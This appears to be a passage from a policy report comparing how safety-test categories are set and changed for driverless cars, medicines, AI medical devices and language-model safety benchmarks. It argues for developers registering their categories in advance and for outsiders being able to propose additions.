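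Even here, the manufacturer controls an important part of the test. In several tests, an object blocks the car's path. The regulation lists eight places to put it, such as behind a curve or near the top of a ramp, but the manufacturer specifies its size, based on the smallest vulnerable road user that the system "is able to detect and react to". If a system couldn't detect a crawling toddler, the definition would call for a larger object. The regulation separately requires the car to avoid all collisions with people in its path, and the authority can ask for extra tests, so an authority that noticed this gap could close it.

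The United Nations rules give manufacturers more freedom. In June 2026 the United States, China, Japan and Europe voted for a global technical regulation and a matching UN regulation on automated driving, according to NHTSA. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, the rules rely less on strict pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring after release. A *safety case* is an organized argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the manufacturer describes the ODD, identifies the hazards and shows that it has tested the system sufficiently. Once the vehicles are in use, the manufacturer must investigate and report safety problems.

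An authority that receives a safety case may think of a scenario the manufacturer left out. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarizes a proposal from the engineering society SAE under which the authority could name the missing scenario, request more evidence under an agreed protocol, and vary the tests the manufacturer had already run, including at the edge of the operational design domain (ODD) or beyond it. This would check the manufacturer's choice of categories, but in April 2026 it was only a proposal.

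The vote binds some countries more than others. The UN regulation takes effect for each party to the underlying agreement that does not object or opt out, according to a notice by the United Nations (2026). The United States belongs to a different agreement. Members of that agreement are expected to start their own process for adopting some or all of the rules, but can decline by giving written reasons, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

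### Medicines and AI medical devices

A drug company usually names its subgroups in the trial protocol or analysis plan, before anyone compares the treatments. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the results and can ask for more analyses. Its regulations require an application for a new drug to break down the results by at least sex, age and race, so a company that dislikes its results in older patients can't leave age out.

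The FDA can also write a category into the approval itself. In 2015 it approved gefitinib as a first treatment for advanced lung cancer only in patients whose tumors had particular EGFR mutations, as detected by an approved test. Carmakers in the United States face no close equivalent unless they need an exemption.

Manufacturers of AI medical devices propose the intended use and the tests. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which recommends test data that represent the intended patients and results broken down by subgroup, including sex, age and race. The draft isn't binding, and final FDA guidance generally isn't either. A manufacturer could break results down by sex, age and race and still miss the effect of chest drains, because treated and untreated patients can be of any sex, age or race. An FDA reviewer with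 experience of collapsed lungs might ask for separate results for treated and untreated patients, but this isn't guaranteed.

The FDA has a more useful arrangement for software that keeps changing. Its final guidance of December 2024 describes a *predetermined change control plan*, in which the manufacturer lists the updates it intends to make, the tests each must pass and the criteria for passing. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can release those updates without a new application. The plan therefore sets the categories and limits before the new version exists. Nobody had to agree on such a plan before Waymo's August 2025 software release, and one would not have helped if it had omitted stopped school buses.

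### Committees, policies and codes for language models

MLCommons chose AILuminate's twelve hazards by consensus. Ghosh and colleagues describe a working group that is open to anyone but consists mainly of researchers and engineers. Volunteers lead its eight workstreams. Staff of Google, Meta and NVIDIA co-wrote the paper. One of the group's three chairs works at Google, and the benchmark has graded Google's Gemma 2 model. That is a conflict of interest, though there is no evidence that any company used its influence to keep a hazard off the list. A group without developers would also know less about how the systems fail.

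The group also includes people from universities, civil society and a Stanford mental health laboratory. But its paper lists bias among the exploratory studies instead of the twelve hazards, so a system that gives worse answers to some groups of people could still earn a good grade. The hazards and guidelines are public, but the official test is secret. MLCommons also keeps prompts in reserve, which it can rotate into the test and use to check whether developers have tuned their systems to the old ones.

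*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (Zeng, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) sorts risks from eight government policies (from the European Union, the United States and China) and sixteen company policies into 314 detailed categories. A risk needs to appear in only one of these documents to get onto the list, so a single company can't remove a risk by leaving it out of its own policy. The weakness is that the list contains only risks that a government or company had already written down.

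Developers of the most capable models can sign the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights. They set their own criteria for acceptable risk and submit them to the EU's AI Office in a safety framework.

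The Code and AILuminate overlap only partly. Both cover weapons of mass destruction and hacking, which AILuminate counts as a nonviolent crime. But AILuminate doesn't test for loss of control, and the Code's four named risks don't include self-harm or hate. A developer could do well on one list without learning much about how its model would do on the other.

Yu and colleagues classified 210 safety benchmarks by the kinds of risk each could discover, and found only two that search for dangers nobody had anticipated. Most of them, 170 (81%), test only known risks defined in advance, usually with fixed prompts. Another 33 look for new examples of a known kind of risk, such as new ways to get past a model's safeguards. These counts cover only benchmarks, and companies also test safety by hiring people to explore their models freely.

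Yu and colleagues also report that 72 benchmarks (34%) "explicitly specify the risks they uncover". The wording is confusing, but they most likely mean that these benchmarks state which risks or problems they leave out, since the passage is about documenting blind spots and its examples are limitations such as test items leaking into training data. Readers of the other benchmarks would have to work out what is missing themselves.

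The procedures differ most in who can add a category:

| Procedure | Who proposes the categories | Who can change or add to them | Settled before results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US driverless cars with ordinary controls | Developer | Developer, though states can restrict operation | No federal rule requires it |
| Zoox's US exemption | Zoox and NHTSA | NHTSA | Operating limits are, but NHTSA can revise them |
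| EU valet parking | The Commission lists tests and the manufacturer selects | National authority | Mostly, though the authority can add tests |
| New medicines in the US | Drug company, with sex, age and race required | Drug company and FDA | Usually |
| AI devices with a change control plan | Manufacturer | Manufacturer, with FDA authorization | Yes, for planned updates |
| AILuminate | Open working group | The working group | Yes, for each version |
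| AIR 2024 | Academics, from 24 policies | The academics | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | The Code names four and developers identify others | Developers add risks beyond the four | Only the four |

People who might be harmed can join the MLCommons group or comment on government rules, but none of these procedures gives them the right to add a category to a particular system's test.

### What each candidate knows and wants

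Developers know most about how their systems work and where people use them. Only Waymo knows how often its cars encounter a stopped school bus, and its engineers were in the best position to see that new predictions could interfere with an old feature. A taxonomy written without developers would miss such failures.

Companies also gain from favorable categories, and they don't have to be dishonest to choose them. Tesla had arguments for counting tow-away crashes for the average driver, but this made its advantage look about three times as large as counting airbag crashes would have. Waymo's baseline for injury crashes in San Francisco is five times as high as the insurance institute's because of a series of choices that are each defensible. When several definitions are reasonable, a company that already knows the results has a strong incentive to choose the most flattering one. Outsiders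 can't tell whether this happened unless the company committed to a definition before seeing the results.

Independent evaluators have less reason to make the system look safe, but they often lack the data. Goodall had to estimate Autopilot's mix of roads from 28 cars, and researchers who test chatbots don't know what most users ask. Independent evaluators also make mistakes, such as the AgentDojo scores that were probably inverted. Access to data would solve more of these problems than independence alone. The EU Code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to use qualified outside evaluators for systemic risks, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find any evaluators after a proper search. The developer still appoints them, so an evaluator who hopes for more work may hesitate to add a category the developer would dislike.

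Of the groups on this list, only regulators can compel disclosure and keep unsafe products off the market, but they write rules slowly. Between 2012 and 2015 Congress ordered NHTSA to issue 22 rules, and by 2022 the agency had finished six, all late, according to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026). Its staff then fell from a peak of 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026. NHTSA last published guidance on driverless systems in 2017, and its *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment* gives the public at least a year to comment on the replacement. The UN process is no faster, with final drafts of the next amendments due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

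Regulators move faster once they know about a failure. NHTSA opened its school bus investigation 25 days after the first violation that Waymo traced to its software. NHTSA says its follow-up on crash reports contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls from June 2025 to July 2026. This suggests that regulators should have the power to add a category to a company's tests at short notice, without a new rule each time, as they do under the EU's valet parking rules. An official could add categories arbitrarily, so the company should be able to see the reasons and appeal.

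Affected people sometimes notice a problem before anyone else measures it. The Austin school district counted violations that were not in any crash database. But it could only ask Waymo to suspend service during school hours, and Waymo declined. Chatbot users who receive bad advice about self-harm have no similar organization to collect their cases, and nearly everyone is a potential victim of a biological weapon. Patient groups and children's charities can speak for some of these people, but they may represent their most active members better than the rest.

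People close to a harm may also give little weight to the harm that preventing it would cause other people. By the rough estimate in the school bus section, the shutdown the district wanted would probably have caused more injuries than it prevented. That is no reason to ignore the district's category, because an outsider can be right about what evaluators should measure and wrong about how strict the limit should be. The right to add a category should therefore not include the right to set its pass mark. Regulators are better placed to set it because they can weigh harms to different groups and have to answer for the result.

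### Fixed tests and what developers do with them

A fixed standard makes systems comparable and stops companies from writing their own tests, but it also lets them improve only what is tested. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety ran into this problem with crash tests. In 2012 it began testing what happens when the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier, and manufacturers strengthened their cars. In 2016 it ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had good ratings for the driver's side. Only one did well enough to earn a good rating. The original test had made cars safer for drivers, but a good rating for front-corner crashes showed protection only on the driver's side.

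The institute started rating the passenger side the following year, without needing the manufacturers' consent or a new law. US federal standards are harder to change. NHTSA explains that, by law, their tests must be objective and must allow manufacturers to make sure that their vehicles comply. That protects companies from arbitrary decisions but makes it difficult for the agency to use secret tests like those in AILuminate.

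Keeping test prompts secret helps only within the categories being tested. Developers who know the twelve hazards can train a model to handle all of them well, even on prompts it has never seen, and still neglect a thirteenth. An evaluator can reduce this risk by adding categories at unpredictable times. Scores from different years would then cover different things, but reporting the old categories separately for a few years would still allow a comparison.

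### Registering categories and letting outsiders add to them

No candidate has the knowledge, independence and authority to write the categories alone, but they can divide the work. The developer could register its categories, weights, outcome definitions and pass rule before testing. Outsiders would then have a set period to propose additions, and a regulator or independent body would decide which to accept. For language models, the categories could be public and the prompts secret.

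Medicine offers the best evidence that registration changes behavior. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared large heart disease trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of 25 published later, after researchers had begun registering their main outcome in advance, only 2 (8%) did. Registration may not explain the whole drop, because other things also changed over those decades, including the quality of the usual care that researchers compared new treatments with. The comparison also covers only main outcomes, not subgroups. Still, the drop is large and in the direction one would expect if researchers had previously been choosing favorable outcomes.

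Registering a plan doesn't ensure that developers will follow it. When Gao and colleagues compared published subgroup analyses with their protocols, only 19% matched completely. Someone has to check the final report against the registered plan, and a developer that departs from the plan should have to explain why. Registration also can't correct a bad plan. A carmaker could register an ODD that omits school buses and then follow its plan perfectly, so outsiders need a chance to object before testing begins.

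There is less evidence about outside additions. Yu and colleagues recommend online portals where people can submit tests, with checks on quality, credit for contributors and a record of each version. AIR-BENCH Live has shown that a list can grow without waiting for a committee, but its software takes the additions from laws and policies, not from people who have seen a failure. The EU's rules for valet parking took effect only in March 2026, so it is too early to know how often authorities will demand extra scenarios or what they will find.

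Additions create problems of their own. Suppose a system fails 13% of the time in one of twelve equally weighted categories and 1% in the other eleven, so that its average is 2%. If its developer persuades the organizers to add twelve easy categories in which it also fails 1% of the time, the average becomes

(23 × 1% + 13%) ÷ 24 = 1.5%

With a limit of 1.8%, the system would now pass without having improved. New categories should therefore have their own results and limits, and should stay out of the overall score until the next version of the test. A developer could then add any number of easy categories without hiding the bad one.

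Long lists also produce false alarms. If outsiders add 20 categories and a safe system has a 5% chance of failing each by bad luck, it will fail at least one 64% of the time. Counting a failure only if the system fails the same category again on new cases would reduce that chance to about 5%. The second round would take time and money, and a developer should not release the system in the meantime if the suspected failure could kill people.

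The same rule suits categories that someone proposes after an accident. Nobody could have registered every problem in advance, so evaluators should test for stopped school buses even if the original plan left them out. But the incidents that prompted a category give a poor estimate of its failure rate, since people noticed them because they were failures. The evaluator should count new encounters, including the ones in which the car waited for the bus.
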